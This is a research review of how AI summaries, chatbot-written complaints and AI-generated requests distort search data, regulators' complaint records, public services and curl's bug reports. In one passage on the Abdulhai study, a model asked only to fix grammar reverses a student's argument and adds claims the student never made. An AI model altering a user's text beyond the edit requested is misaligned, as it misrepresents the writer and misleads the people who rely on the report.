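The best evidence on AI summaries comes from a randomised experiment reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). In early 2026, 1,065 US desktop users installed a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid Google's AI Overviews and moved the ordinary results up. Where Google produced an overview, users who could see it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for those who could not. The summaries cut clicks by 38% and made searches without any click 33% more common. Agarwal (2026) later gave slightly higher figures of 39.8% and 34.5%.

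The two groups clicked equally often on searches that produced no overview, as expected if the overviews caused the difference. The main doubt is whether the result holds for other people, since the participants all used Chrome on a desktop computer and came from a site that pays people to take part in research.

Google disputes the broader claim that traffic is falling. Liz Reid, its head of search, wrote in August 2025 that total clicks were "relatively stable" and that reports of a decline rested on flawed methods. Her statement and the experiment could both be right if people now search more but click less often per search.

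Hiding the summaries did not change how many searches people made, which is equally important for monitoring. A nowcast that counts queries would therefore have been unaffected during those two weeks, while a monitor that counts visits to health websites would have lost more than a third of its signal wherever a summary appeared.

The experiment, which counted all searches over two weeks, is better evidence than Pew's data on whether summaries also cut follow-up searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed Pew's data on the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People ended their session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, against 16% of visits to pages without one, and the gap remained after adjustment for the length and form of the query and for differences between people. This doesn't necessarily mean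 that they stopped searching, because the researchers counted a session as over if someone left the browser for five seconds or more, and that person could easily return and search again a minute later.

The finding may not extend to tools that replace the results page. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, cite two randomised experiments in which people who used search tools built on language models made fewer queries. Agarwal and Sen also sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search page, but many dropped out or installed other extensions to get round it, so the results for that group are only exploratory. People also leave much less browsing data when they use ChatGPT than when they use Google. Shi and colleagues found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries, although a session and a query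 are not quite the same unit.

Google can also change how often AI summaries appear for a particular illness. Aral and colleagues ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, so any difference had to come from Google, not its users. The share of Covid queries with an AI summary rose from 1% to 66%. For health queries in general, the 2025 share was 58% worldwide. These shares come from a fixed set of test queries and are higher than those in everyday searching, which were 18% in Pew's data from March 2025 and 42% in Agarwal and Sen's experiment.

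By a rough calculation, such a change could reduce the Covid clicks that a monitor counts by about 25%, with no change in illness or in the number of searches. This assumes that a summary cuts clicks on Covid searches by 38%, as it did for searches in general in the experiment, and that the share of Covid searches with a summary rises from 1% to 66%. Clicks about other diseases would fall by different amounts. In France, where Aral and colleagues found no AI Overviews in 2025, clicks would not fall at all.

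The loss is already measurable on Wikipedia. Google launched AI summaries for all US users in May 2024. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared visits from search engines to about half a million English articles with visits to the same articles in German and French, whose readers mostly live in countries that did not yet have the summaries. After the launch, English traffic fell by 5.45% relative to German and by 4.82% relative to French, or about 100 million visits a month. Similar results against both languages make a coincidence less likely, although something else that affected only English readers could have contributed. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on people who saw the summaries was probably larger.

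### Whether search-based surveillance still works

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether search-based disease surveillance still works now that so many people use chatbots. Researchers are still developing the method. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025) describes a way to reduce noise in Google Trends data and demonstrates it on US flu. Cleaning the data cannot recover questions that people asked a chatbot instead of Google. Those questions are in AI companies' logs, which outsiders generally cannot see.

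Flu would be the easiest case to test. For each recent season, researchers could repeat the ARGO team's comparison between a nowcast that includes search data and one that uses only official figures, and measure how much the searches still reduce the error. If chatbots have weakened the signal, that benefit should have shrunk since 2023. An unusual flu season could also shrink it, so a larger decline in the states or age groups that use chatbots most would be stronger evidence.

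## How AI-assisted writing changes the content of reports

Search logs don't include the questions people ask a chatbot instead of a search engine. Regulators still receive complaints that people draft with a chatbot, but the chatbot has chosen some of the words. Analysts rely on those words to sort complaints, judge how urgent they are and notice new problems. The best evidence on AI-assisted complaints comes from those sent to the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, which publishes the text of a complaint if the consumer agrees.

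### Estimating the share of AI-assisted text

The CFPB's data do not show who used an assistant, so researchers have to estimate it from the text. The population method estimates the share for a whole body of text without judging any single complaint. It treats the text as a mixture:

**observed word distribution = (1 − *a*) × human word distribution + *a* × AI word distribution**

Here *a* is the share of AI-assisted text. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, applied the method to 687,241 complaints filed between January 2022 and August 2024:

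1. Count how often each word appears in complaints from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. This gives the human distribution.
2. Have a language model, GPT-3.5, reduce human complaints to bullet points and then expand the points into full complaints. Word counts from these give the AI distribution.
3. Take up to 2,000 complaints from each later month and find the value of *a* that best fits their words.

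The method works because language models overuse certain words. In peer reviews for a 2024 machine-learning conference, a sentence was 34.7 times as likely as before to contain "meticulous", according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026), a dissertation by the same lead author. As a simplified example, suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 9% of AI sentences. If it appears in 2.2% of this month's sentences, then *a* = (2.2 − 1) ÷ (9 − 1) = 15%.

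The document method gives every text a score and counts the texts above a cutoff. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) ran 1,134,512 complaints from March 2015 to March 2024 through a commercial detector. They labelled a complaint "Likely-AI" if the detector gave a probability of AI assistance of 99% or more. The detector was Winston AI, and a rival product agreed with it 94.1% of the time, according to an earlier version of the paper (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2025).

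The result depends on how many AI-assisted texts the cutoff catches (the detection rate) and how many human texts it flags by mistake:

**flagged share = *a* × detection rate + (1 − *a*) × false-positive rate**

If a strict cutoff caught 60% of AI-assisted complaints and flagged no human ones, a flagged share of 9.8% would mean a true share of about 16%. A looser cutoff would catch more, but when Shin and colleagues tried cutoffs of 80% and 70%, the detector also flagged more complaints written before ChatGPT's release, and those flags must be errors.

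Some detectors are useless for estimating what share of a set of texts is AI-written. Liang mixed human and AI-written peer reviews in known proportions and found that three published detectors gave almost the same estimate whatever the true share was.

### Two estimates for the same database

| | Liang and colleagues | Shin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | Sentences | Whole complaints |
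| Estimate before ChatGPT | 1.5% | Near 0% |
| August 2023 | 15.3% | – |
| March 2024 | – | 9.8% |
| August 2024 | 17.7% | – |

The 99% cutoff probably accounts for most of the gap. If someone writes half a complaint and has ChatGPT write the rest, the complaint may well score below 99% and count as human, but the population method can still count the half ChatGPT wrote. AI-written complaints may also be longer than others, so they would make up a larger share of sentences than of complaints.

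Liang and colleagues' method also slightly overestimates the share of AI text. In their tests on complaints with a known share, it estimated 1.8% for a true share of 0% and 17.1% for a true share of 15%. Correcting for this error lowers the August 2024 figure from 17.7% to about 15.7%. Other researchers sometimes misquote the figure. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026) cites it as 18% of complaints, but it is a share of sentences.

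Copied complaints complicate both estimates. McKenna (2026) reports in *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun* that three in five complaint texts from 2025 exactly matched another text, so a single AI-written template could be counted thousands of times.

### Whether AI use really levelled off

Liang and colleagues' estimate rose by almost 14 points in the nine months after ChatGPT's release, but by only 2.4 points in the following year. They suggest that most people inclined to use AI may already have been doing so, or that newer models' writing is harder to detect.

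The one-word example shows how the second explanation would work. Suppose that a newer model uses the telltale word in only 5% of its sentences instead of 9%, and that the true share of AI text has doubled to 30%. The word now appears in 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.2% of sentences, the same as before. A researcher who still used the old AI distribution would again estimate 15% and report a plateau.

Liang and colleagues partly tested this on corporate press releases by replacing GPT-3.5 with a version of GPT-4 from August 2024. The estimates rose only slightly and followed the same path over time. This suggests the levelling off was at least partly real in 2024, although the test did not cover complaints, models from other companies, or the models people use now.

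There seems to be no published estimate for CFPB complaints after August 2024. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful recent estimate of AI-assisted text, but for web pages. It uses a sample of 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrects for the detectors' errors, which are allowed to differ by language and type of site. It estimates that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. AI writing in general is therefore unlikely to have reached its limit in 2024. The trend in complaints may differ, because a business filling a website has different reasons to use AI from a person disputing a bank charge.

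*The New Pro Se* (2026) examined complaints that people without a lawyer filed in US federal civil courts. It flagged those with unusually even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and many words typical of AI. After AI tools became available, the net increase in flagged complaints was 13.9% among those written freely and 4.3% among those on a standard form, perhaps because a form leaves less room for prose.

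A senior caseworker for Britain's Labour Party thought that half of the emails received there involved AI in some way, according to Kommersant (2026), which cites The Guardian. This is one person's impression of one inbox, but the published figure of 18% is more than two years old and could easily be too low now.

### Whether better wording gets better results

Shin and colleagues also found that, after ChatGPT's release, companies granted relief, such as a refund or a corrected record, for 49.3% of Likely-AI complaints, compared with 39.9% of complaints that scored 5% or less. AI assistance may not have caused this gap, because people who use it may have stronger cases or push harder.

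To separate the effect of AI from the kind of person who uses it, the researchers used instrumental variables. An instrument is something that influences whether people use AI but has no other influence on whether they get relief. Shin and colleagues chose two, both measured by zip code in a census survey from 2017–2021:

- the share of households with internet access, because people need a connection to use ChatGPT
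- the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home, because they have more to gain from help with English

Both instruments predicted whether a complaint was Likely-AI. Using 244,407 complaints, the researchers first predicted each complaint's chance of being Likely-AI from the instruments and other information. They used the difference between this prediction and the detector's result to stand in for the unmeasured reasons why a person used AI. They then estimated the effect of AI on relief while holding constant that difference, the month, state, product, type of problem, and local income and education. They also controlled for the complaint's content with an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents the meaning of a text.

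AI assistance raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 4.9 to 8.9). The analysis also suggested that people who used AI would have been less likely than others to get relief had they not used it.

The estimate depends on the assumption that the instruments affect relief only through AI. The assumption would fail if, for example, companies treated customers from immigrant neighbourhoods differently for other reasons. Shin and colleagues checked this on 624,588 complaints from January 2017 to October 2022, and neither instrument predicted relief. This supports the assumption but doesn't rule out a new link that appeared after 2022, such as credit repair firms becoming more active in the same areas. The confidence interval is also surprisingly narrow. Zip codes predict any one person's use of AI only weakly, so much of the apparent precision probably comes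 from the form of the statistical model.

AI may also bring in people who would not otherwise have complained, and their cases may be different. Shin and colleagues therefore ran three experiments with 1,010 people in total. Participants imagined that they handled complaints for a company and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer money. Some complaints were originals from the CFPB database, and others were versions that ChatGPT had edited for clarity, coherence or professionalism without changing the facts. No participant in the first two experiments saw two versions of the same complaint.

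| Experiment | Participants | Complaints | Effect of editing, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 301 online participants | 20 originals, 60 edited versions | 0.31 (0.14 to 0.48) |
| 2 | 303 graduates who had worked in finance | The same 80 | 0.32 (0.16 to 0.49) |
| 3 | 406 people who had worked in finance | 50 originals, 50 edited versions of similar length | 0.17 (0.04 to 0.31) |

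A pilot study helps show how large a third of a point is. In it, 216 people rated 108 real complaints from before ChatGPT, half of which had led companies to pay. Those complaints scored 0.53 points higher than the rest, a gap that reflects everything that distinguished successful complaints from unsuccessful ones. In the first two experiments, better wording alone raised ratings by more than half that gap. In the third experiment, it raised them by about a third of the gap. Longer text may explain part of the effect in the first two experiments, although the third also used different complaints and edited them only for clarity.

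The participants were not spending a company's money, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain. The experiments do show that wording can sway readers even when the facts are the same, and the CFPB data are consistent with this.

### Relief as evidence of harm

If wording alone can change the outcome of a complaint, a higher rate of relief does not have to mean more harm. A regulator might misread an increase if it treats relief as a sign that a complaint was justified, on the grounds that companies rarely pay without a reason.

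Suppose two banks treat their customers equally badly and grant relief for 40% of complaints written without AI. At the first bank 10% of complainants use AI, and at the second 60% do. If AI adds 6.9 percentage points to the chance of relief, the banks' overall relief rates will be 40.7% and 44.1%. A larger share of complaints against the second bank will appear justified, only because more of its complainants use AI.

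The same bias would have little effect on a national trend. If AI use rose from zero to 18% of complaints, the overall rate of relief would rise by about 1.2 points. Companies' incentives can matter far more. The Consumer Federation of America (2025), an advocacy group, reports that just under half of complaints historically led to relief, but fewer than 5% did by November 2025. It argues that companies no longer expect anyone to hold them accountable. Some recent cases were still open, so the final figure may be higher, but AI-assisted wording could not explain a fall of that size.

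Even before ChatGPT existed, companies presumably favoured people who wrote well, so relief was never clean evidence of harm. If nearly everyone used an assistant, that advantage would shrink, and relief might depend more on the facts. Comparisons between groups are least reliable while some groups use AI much more than others. Companies may also learn to discount polished complaints, but Shin and colleagues' data end in March 2024, which is too early to show this.

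### What rewriting removes

A complaint written without help contains hints of things the writer did not mean to reveal, such as age, education or mood. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of this information is lost when a language model rewrites a text. The researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini rewrite essays and other texts by people whose personal traits they knew, then tested whether software trained on the originals could still identify those traits.

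Rewriting made the software less accurate for every trait. The loss was greatest for age, where accuracy fell from 0.351 to 0.260 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scored 0.244. This removed about 85% of the software's advantage over random guessing for age, compared with about 36% for gender.

The rewritten texts systematically made writers seem older, more often male and more often Democrats than they were. An analyst who estimated complainants' ages from their writing could therefore mistake a rise in AI use for a rise in complaints from older people. Sourati and colleagues point out that losing these clues about the writer also has a benefit, because people can use them to discriminate against the writer.

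Mood matters more for monitoring harm because organisations use it to decide which messages to read first. Chen and Chen asked four small open models to "polish" messages that people had rated for qualities such as hostility, politeness and distress. They then measured how well software could still recover those ratings.

The results depended heavily on the model. Qwen3-14B changed about 10% of the words and kept at least 94% of every signal. Llama-3.1-8B changed 36% of the words and kept 98% of the topic signal, 86% of the distress signal, 67% of the politeness signal and only 42% of the hostility signal. It deleted profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it. One writer's "some drunk moron will start another one soon" became a calm prediction of another incident.

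The polished messages scored higher for distress than the originals at every level, but the calmest messages rose most, which narrowed the gap between calm and desperate writers. If the effect carries over to complaints, a regulator could see average distress scores rise while finding it harder to tell who needs help first.

Part of the problem was that the software had learned from unpolished text, so Chen and Chen retrained it on polished messages. This recovered 39% of the lost information about hostility but none of the lost information about distress. Messages from very different writers had become nearly identical, and retraining can't help the software distinguish between people who send the same words.

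Chen and Chen also simulated a system that ranks messages by hostility when half of the senders use Llama to polish their writing. The system identified 73% of the most hostile senders who wrote without Llama, but only 6% of those who used it. A complaints team that prioritised angry messages would similarly make people wait longer if they had used an assistant to sound reasonable.

These tests used software to read short English messages, such as tweets and online comments. Staff at a regulator would also see the facts of the case, and a larger model might preserve more of the tone. The results still suggest that AI assistance distorts counts by topic less than it distorts judgments of urgency. That would help a regulator that counts mortgage complaints, although Chen and Chen's test had only six broad topics and the CFPB distinguishes some 200 types of problem.

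Rewriting also makes different people's texts more alike. Sourati and colleagues found that it typically reduced the variation in the complexity of people's writing by 21% to 50% across the models and datasets they tested. Analysts who look for near-identical complaints to detect a template could mistake independent complainants for a coordinated campaign. They could also miss a new type of fraud if assistants replaced victims' odd but specific phrases with standard ones. Researchers do not seem to have measured either error in complaint data.

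### What rewriting adds or changes

An assistant can also change what a report claims. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. One student had argued that America was perhaps not ready for such cars because the perks did not outweigh the cons. Anthropic's Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote instead that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also added that tension over the cars would last until production costs fell, though the student had not mentioned production costs.

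A similar edit could change what a complaint alleges. "They did not tell me about the fee until I had signed" might become "They did not disclose the fee", which describes a more serious offence. The consumer might not notice, or might prefer the stronger version.

Sourati and colleagues concluded that rewriting preserves the core meaning, which seems to contradict this. The two groups used different models and instructions, but they also measured meaning differently. Sourati and colleagues compared embeddings of whole texts, and 87% of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity, where 1 means identical. Two long complaints that differ only in a date, an amount or the word "not" could easily score that high. Shin and colleagues' statistical control for content has the same weakness, so some of the 6.9-point effect could come from altered facts as well as better wording.

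The models in Abdulhai and colleagues' study also cut pronouns by 40% to 60% in general revisions and added both positive and negative emotional words. In a complaint, removing pronouns could make it harder for an investigator to see who did what, for example if "I rang them twice and she hung up" became "multiple attempts at contact were unsuccessful".

More extensive help can change the writer's position. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Those who relied on it heavily were 69% more likely than people without access to write an essay that took no side. People chose how much to use the chatbot, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

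Peer reviews from a 2026 machine-learning conference show what may happen in a real reporting system. Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 9,000 pairs of reviews, with one human-written and one AI-written review of the same paper in each pair. Scores in the AI-written reviews were a full point higher on average, and those reviews focused less on clarity and significance. The quality of the papers cannot explain the difference, but reviewers who have an AI write their reviews may be more lenient anyway.

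Nobody seems to have counted how often AI-assisted complaints contain invented facts. The evidence is mostly testimony from people who receive complaints. *The five-minute complaint and the five-day investigation* (Buck, 2026) describes long, authoritative-looking complaints with little evidence behind them. Buck runs a financial company that has to answer such complaints, so is not a neutral source. *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission* (Brennan, 2026) reports that Ireland's data protection regulator has also asked people to "submit something short and to the point". Long complaints are not necessarily false, but they give investigators more claims to check, and consumers may not have read every line before submitting them.

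### Reports that become clearer

AI assistance can also make a report more useful. Buck accepts that it helps consumers express legitimate concerns. In another of Shin and colleagues' pilot studies, 490 people rated complaints before and after ChatGPT edited them. The average clarity score rose from 4.7 to between 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, and the average professionalism score rose from 4.2 to about 5.9. A clearer complaint is easier to categorise correctly and to investigate, if it is still accurate.

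The benefit may be greatest for people who struggle with written English. Shin and colleagues divided zip codes into five groups by the share of residents who spoke a language other than English at home. Likely-AI complaints rose earliest in the groups with the highest shares, and the other groups had caught up by 2024. Liang and colleagues found slightly more AI text in areas with fewer graduates (19.9%) than in areas with more (17.4%). These are area averages, so they do not prove that the individual users spoke limited English or lacked a degree.

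The early rise in AI-assisted complaints from immigrant neighbourhoods is probably real, although detectors can mistake non-native English for AI writing. Liang tested seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers, and they wrongly labelled more than half as AI-generated. A detector with that fault should also have flagged many complaints from these neighbourhoods before ChatGPT existed, but Shin and colleagues' detector flagged almost none.

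Without AI assistance, these complainants might write confusing reports that staff misclassify or set aside. A complaint that names the bank, the date and the amount is more useful to an investigator than a vivid one that omits them, even if the assistant has removed the writer's anger. Researchers have tested whether editing makes complaints clearer and more persuasive, but not whether it makes them more complete or more accurate. To find out, they would have to compare assisted and unassisted complaints with bank records or other evidence of what happened.

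Software can help with language without erasing the writer's mood. For comparison, Chen and Chen translated messages into German and back with ordinary translation software, which changed 21% of the words but kept at least 89% of every signal. They attribute the larger losses to the instruction to polish, which leads a model to remove the swearing and repeated exclamation marks that show how upset someone is. When they asked for grammar corrections only, the models changed 3% to 6% of the words. A person who writes in their first language and has software translate it may therefore give a regulator a better idea of their distress than one who asks a chatbot for a professional letter.

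## How cheaper reporting changes the number of reports

AI assistants also affect how many reports people file. A formal complaint that used to take an evening to write can now take five minutes, so people may complain about problems they would once have let go. A simple rule describes the decision:

**a person files if chance of success × benefit > cost of filing**

The left-hand side is the expected benefit, which is $50 for a one-in-ten chance of a $500 refund, for example. The cost includes time, effort and stress as well as any fee. Economists have used versions of this rule since at least 1982, according to *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026).

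Suppose a bank overcharges 11,000 customers. The expected benefit of complaining is $200 for 1,000 of them and $20 for the other 10,000.

| Cost of filing | Who files | Complaints | Share that are serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Only the $200 group | 1,000 | 100% |
| $5 | Everyone | 11,000 | 9% |

Every complaint in the table is true, but as the reporting rate has risen from 9% to 100%, the value of the average complaint has fallen from $200 to about $36. If the regulator can investigate only 1,000 complaints and picks them at random, it will now reach about 91 of the serious cases, whereas before it reached all of them.

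The number of complaints doesn't rise in proportion to the fall in the cost of complaining. A cut from $50 to $25 would add no complaints, while a cut from $25 to $15 would add 10,000. Real losses vary more than in this example, so the increase would be more gradual. But small grievances are probably more common than large ones, so each further cut could add more complaints than the last.

When filing takes little effort, weak and dishonest claims also become worthwhile. A 1% chance of winning $1,000 is worth $10 on average, so a claim is worth filing if the claimant values the effort at $5, but not at $50.

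Schmitz and colleagues also count the effort of finding out what one is entitled to, which an assistant can reduce. Earlier technology made requests easier too. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%. Individuals rarely weigh effort against benefits this neatly, and stigma keeps some people from claiming money they are owed, but Schmitz and colleagues argue that the rule often describes whole populations well.

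### Agentic flooding of public services

Schmitz and colleagues define agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a government service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents, so flooding can include letters that people have ChatGPT write and then submit themselves. Flooding is quantitative if more requests arrive and qualitative if each request becomes longer or more complex.

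To look for cases, they searched 13 areas of government in each of 12 countries. A language model with web search proposed 2,288 services that might be affected. Further models researched the candidates, and a human reviewer decided which to include. Each case had to meet three conditions:

- AI could plausibly make requests to the service easier.
- There was evidence that the requests had changed.
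- The government or a reputable outside source had publicly attributed the change to AI.

84 cases in 11 jurisdictions qualified. Officials named AI in 58 of them (69%), and only outside sources named it in the other 26. In 87% of cases, AI generated text and people handled the rest of the process. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign yet of agents that navigate government websites on their own.

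Requests became more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%, and both happened in half of all cases. In 34 of the study's cases, requests became more complex but not more numerous, so an overseer who only counted requests would have missed the change.

Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. Some letters to the courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. Claimants now challenge refusals more often because doing so is easy, although there is no evidence that they win more often. In Brazil, some people applied for disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates, which is fraud rather than easier access.

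Governments responded to the flooding in 56% of cases, usually with narrow measures such as guidance on using AI. They introduced AI tools of their own in 25% of cases, made requests harder to submit in 17% and made small changes to the service in 15%. Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a consultation on energy policy, and Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Fees and identity checks make filing harder again, including for people with genuine grievances. Schmitz and colleagues judge the strain moderate so far and expect the greatest risk in services such as courts and tax offices, where claims are valuable and difficult paperwork once limited demand.

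The study can't establish whether AI caused any of these surges or how common flooding is. Only 25 cases have figures for the volume of requests, and some of those figures start rising before ChatGPT's release. The 84 cases are about 4% of the services considered, but this is not an estimate of how many services are affected, since services were excluded mainly because nobody had publicly blamed AI.

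Schmitz and colleagues argue that so many separate bodies are unlikely to have made the same mistake about AI. The bodies' agreement is good evidence that people use AI to write requests, since officials can see the invented citations and chatbot style. It is weaker evidence that these people would otherwise have stayed silent. An official who receives a 40-page AI-written objection can't tell whether its author would have sent two handwritten pages a few years earlier.

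The 87% figure also depends on whether officials can notice AI use. A long letter may show signs of AI, but a form with tick boxes and short fields looks the same with or without an assistant's help. If assistants helped twice as many people complete such a form, officials would see only a higher total and might attribute it to something else.

### Rising complaints in the United Kingdom

Several British complaint bodies have reported unusually large increases in complaints. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Devolution is a once-in-a-generation chance to fix broken public services* records 27,625 complaints about English authorities in 2025–26, up 33% in a year. The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales received 4,507, up 27%. The Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, received more than 14,000, up 37%, according to Solicitor News' *Legal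 Ombudsman hit by 37% surge in complaints*.

The ombudsmen mostly blame poor services. In *News from the Ombudsman* (2026), the local government ombudsman, Amerdeep Clarke, attributes the 33% rise to a widening gap between what people expect from public services and what they receive. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Annual report 2025 to 2026* also links record demand to people feeling let down by health and government services.

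Complaints were already increasing before 2025. *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape*, also from the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, compares six British schemes and finds rises of 16% to 42% between 2022–23 and 2024–25. In Wales, complaints about public services rose by 16% over those two years and then by 29% in the following year. The spread of AI assistants could explain this acceleration, but so could a sudden decline in services.

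Local Government Lawyer reports that complaints to the English ombudsman about benefits and tax rose by 67%, compared with 23% for adult care. Schmitz and colleagues would expect a large rise where successful claims bring in money and the rules are complicated. But councils may instead have handled benefits and tax worse than before, so the breakdown by service doesn't show why those complaints rose more.

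If easier filing caused the rise, the average complaint should have become less serious, and the ombudsman should uphold a smaller share. In 2025–26 the English ombudsman decided 22,006 complaints, investigated 4,335 and upheld 3,707, or 17% of those decided. A fall in this share over several years would be useful evidence for this explanation but not proof, because an overloaded ombudsman may investigate a smaller share of complaints even if they are just as serious.

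The European Ombudsman, which handles complaints about EU institutions, provides a clearer example. Its complaints rose by 54% in 2025, from 2,264 to 3,490, and the office believes this was partly because AI tools refer people to it when they ask for help with the EU administration. Inquiries rose by only 19%, from 415 to 492. The office opened about 18 inquiries per 100 complaints in 2024 and 14 in 2025, which amounts to about 6 more inquiries for every 100 extra complaints. The rule predicts this pattern, although limited staff could also have held inquiries down.

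Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service is a counterexample. It received 305,726 complaints in 2024/25, an increase it attributes largely to concerns about motor finance and unaffordable lending. The following year its caseload moved back towards historical levels. In *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*, the service's interim chief credits this to new measures to ensure that complaints arrive with better evidence.

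Consumers used more AI that same year. *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* (Harris, 2026) describes a small sample in which up to a third of replies to the service's initial assessments seemed to be largely AI-written. Some claims companies and lawyers sent more than 200 pages in response to a six-page provisional decision. Total complaints can therefore fall while AI use rises, because a lending scandal or a change in the rules can affect the total more than the effort of writing a complaint does.

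Other evidence from British public bodies is thinner. *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* (Lewis, 2026) reports that Rhondda Cynon Taf council in Wales noticed more complaints that were probably written with AI, in social services and elsewhere. Hospitals say the same, according to Healthcare Conferences UK's *Rising Complaint Volumes and AI-Generated Complaints Add Pressure to NHS Services*. The NHS received more than 256,000 written complaints in a year, almost double the number a decade earlier, but most of that decade was before ChatGPT's release.

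The UK seems to have no national count of AI-written freedom-of-information requests. Public authorities can refuse requests that are too expensive to answer, vexatious or repeated. But Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* notes that official guidance on vexatious requests concerns their burden, motive and value, not how they were written. So even a complete list of refusals might not show how many requests involved AI.

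### What effort used to reveal

A long, specific letter used to help an overloaded complaints officer decide which cases to open first, because few people would spend an evening writing about a trivial problem. Economists call this a costly signal. It is informative because some people find the effort easier or more worthwhile than others do, and it becomes less informative when the effort disappears.

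The best measurements of this loss come from job applications. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers submit a price and a short written proposal. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal was tailored to the job, and click data to measure how long the worker spent on the proposal.

Before language models became common, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored than another improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as a $26 lower price, in a market where prices ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

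After language models spread, employers became much less willing to pay for tailoring, and tailored proposals no longer predicted successful work. Among proposals written with the platform's AI tool, those that took more time tended to be less tailored.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market on the assumption that employers learn nothing from written proposals and judge workers only by price and visible characteristics such as reputation. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than in the market before language models, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Visible characteristics were a poor guide because they explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. The hiring figures come from a model fitted to older data, not from observed hiring.

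A regulator has one advantage over these employers, because it can check a complaint against bank records or other evidence. But it first has to choose which complaints to check, and it may have only their text to go on. Of the 11,000 complaints against the imaginary bank, the 1,000 serious ones might once have stood out for their length and detail. With an assistant, a customer who lost a few dollars can send an equally thorough letter.

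### The flood of bug reports to curl

Software projects that invite reports of security flaws offer unusually good evidence because their maintainers check each report and record the result. One is curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In 2019 the project began paying for reports of genuine vulnerabilities. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published the results on his blog, in posts including *The end of the curl bug-bounty* and *curl summer of bliss*.

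| Period | Number of reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2024 | 477 in about five and a half years | 15.4% |
| 2025 | More than double the earlier rate | Below 5% |
| Spring 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

The average payment had been $1,220, so a report with a 1% chance of being right was worth about $12. Under the filing rule, that would justify ten minutes with a chatbot but not a day of research. This helps explain why, by July 2025, about 20% of submissions were what Stenberg calls "AI slop", and others looked human but were no better.

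Each report occupied three or four maintainers, often for half an hour and sometimes for up to three hours. If three people spend half an hour on every report, they spend about 10 person-hours per real vulnerability when 15.4% of reports are confirmed, and 30 when 5% are. Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports, according to LWN.

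The curl project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Payments can't fully explain the increase in reports, because other projects that paid, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had seen no meaningful increase over the previous year. Stenberg suspected that payments were a large part of the cause but did not know why the problem was worse at curl than elsewhere.

From March 2026 the poor reports almost disappeared, while the total kept growing. Ending payments may have driven away some careless reporters, but that alone should have reduced the number of reports, which instead doubled. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg attributes the change mainly to better tools. Maintainers of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend, which supports his explanation.

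Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that by autumn, every vulnerability report curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent. Rejecting AI-written reports would have removed a lot of worthless ones in 2025, but a year later it would have removed all the reports of real vulnerabilities.

Because of the improvement, curl's maintainers could no longer dismiss most reports quickly. To get some rest, they refused all vulnerability reports during July 2026 except those from customers with paid support. Anyone tracking curl's security by counting reports would have seen the number collapse that month for reasons unrelated to the software.

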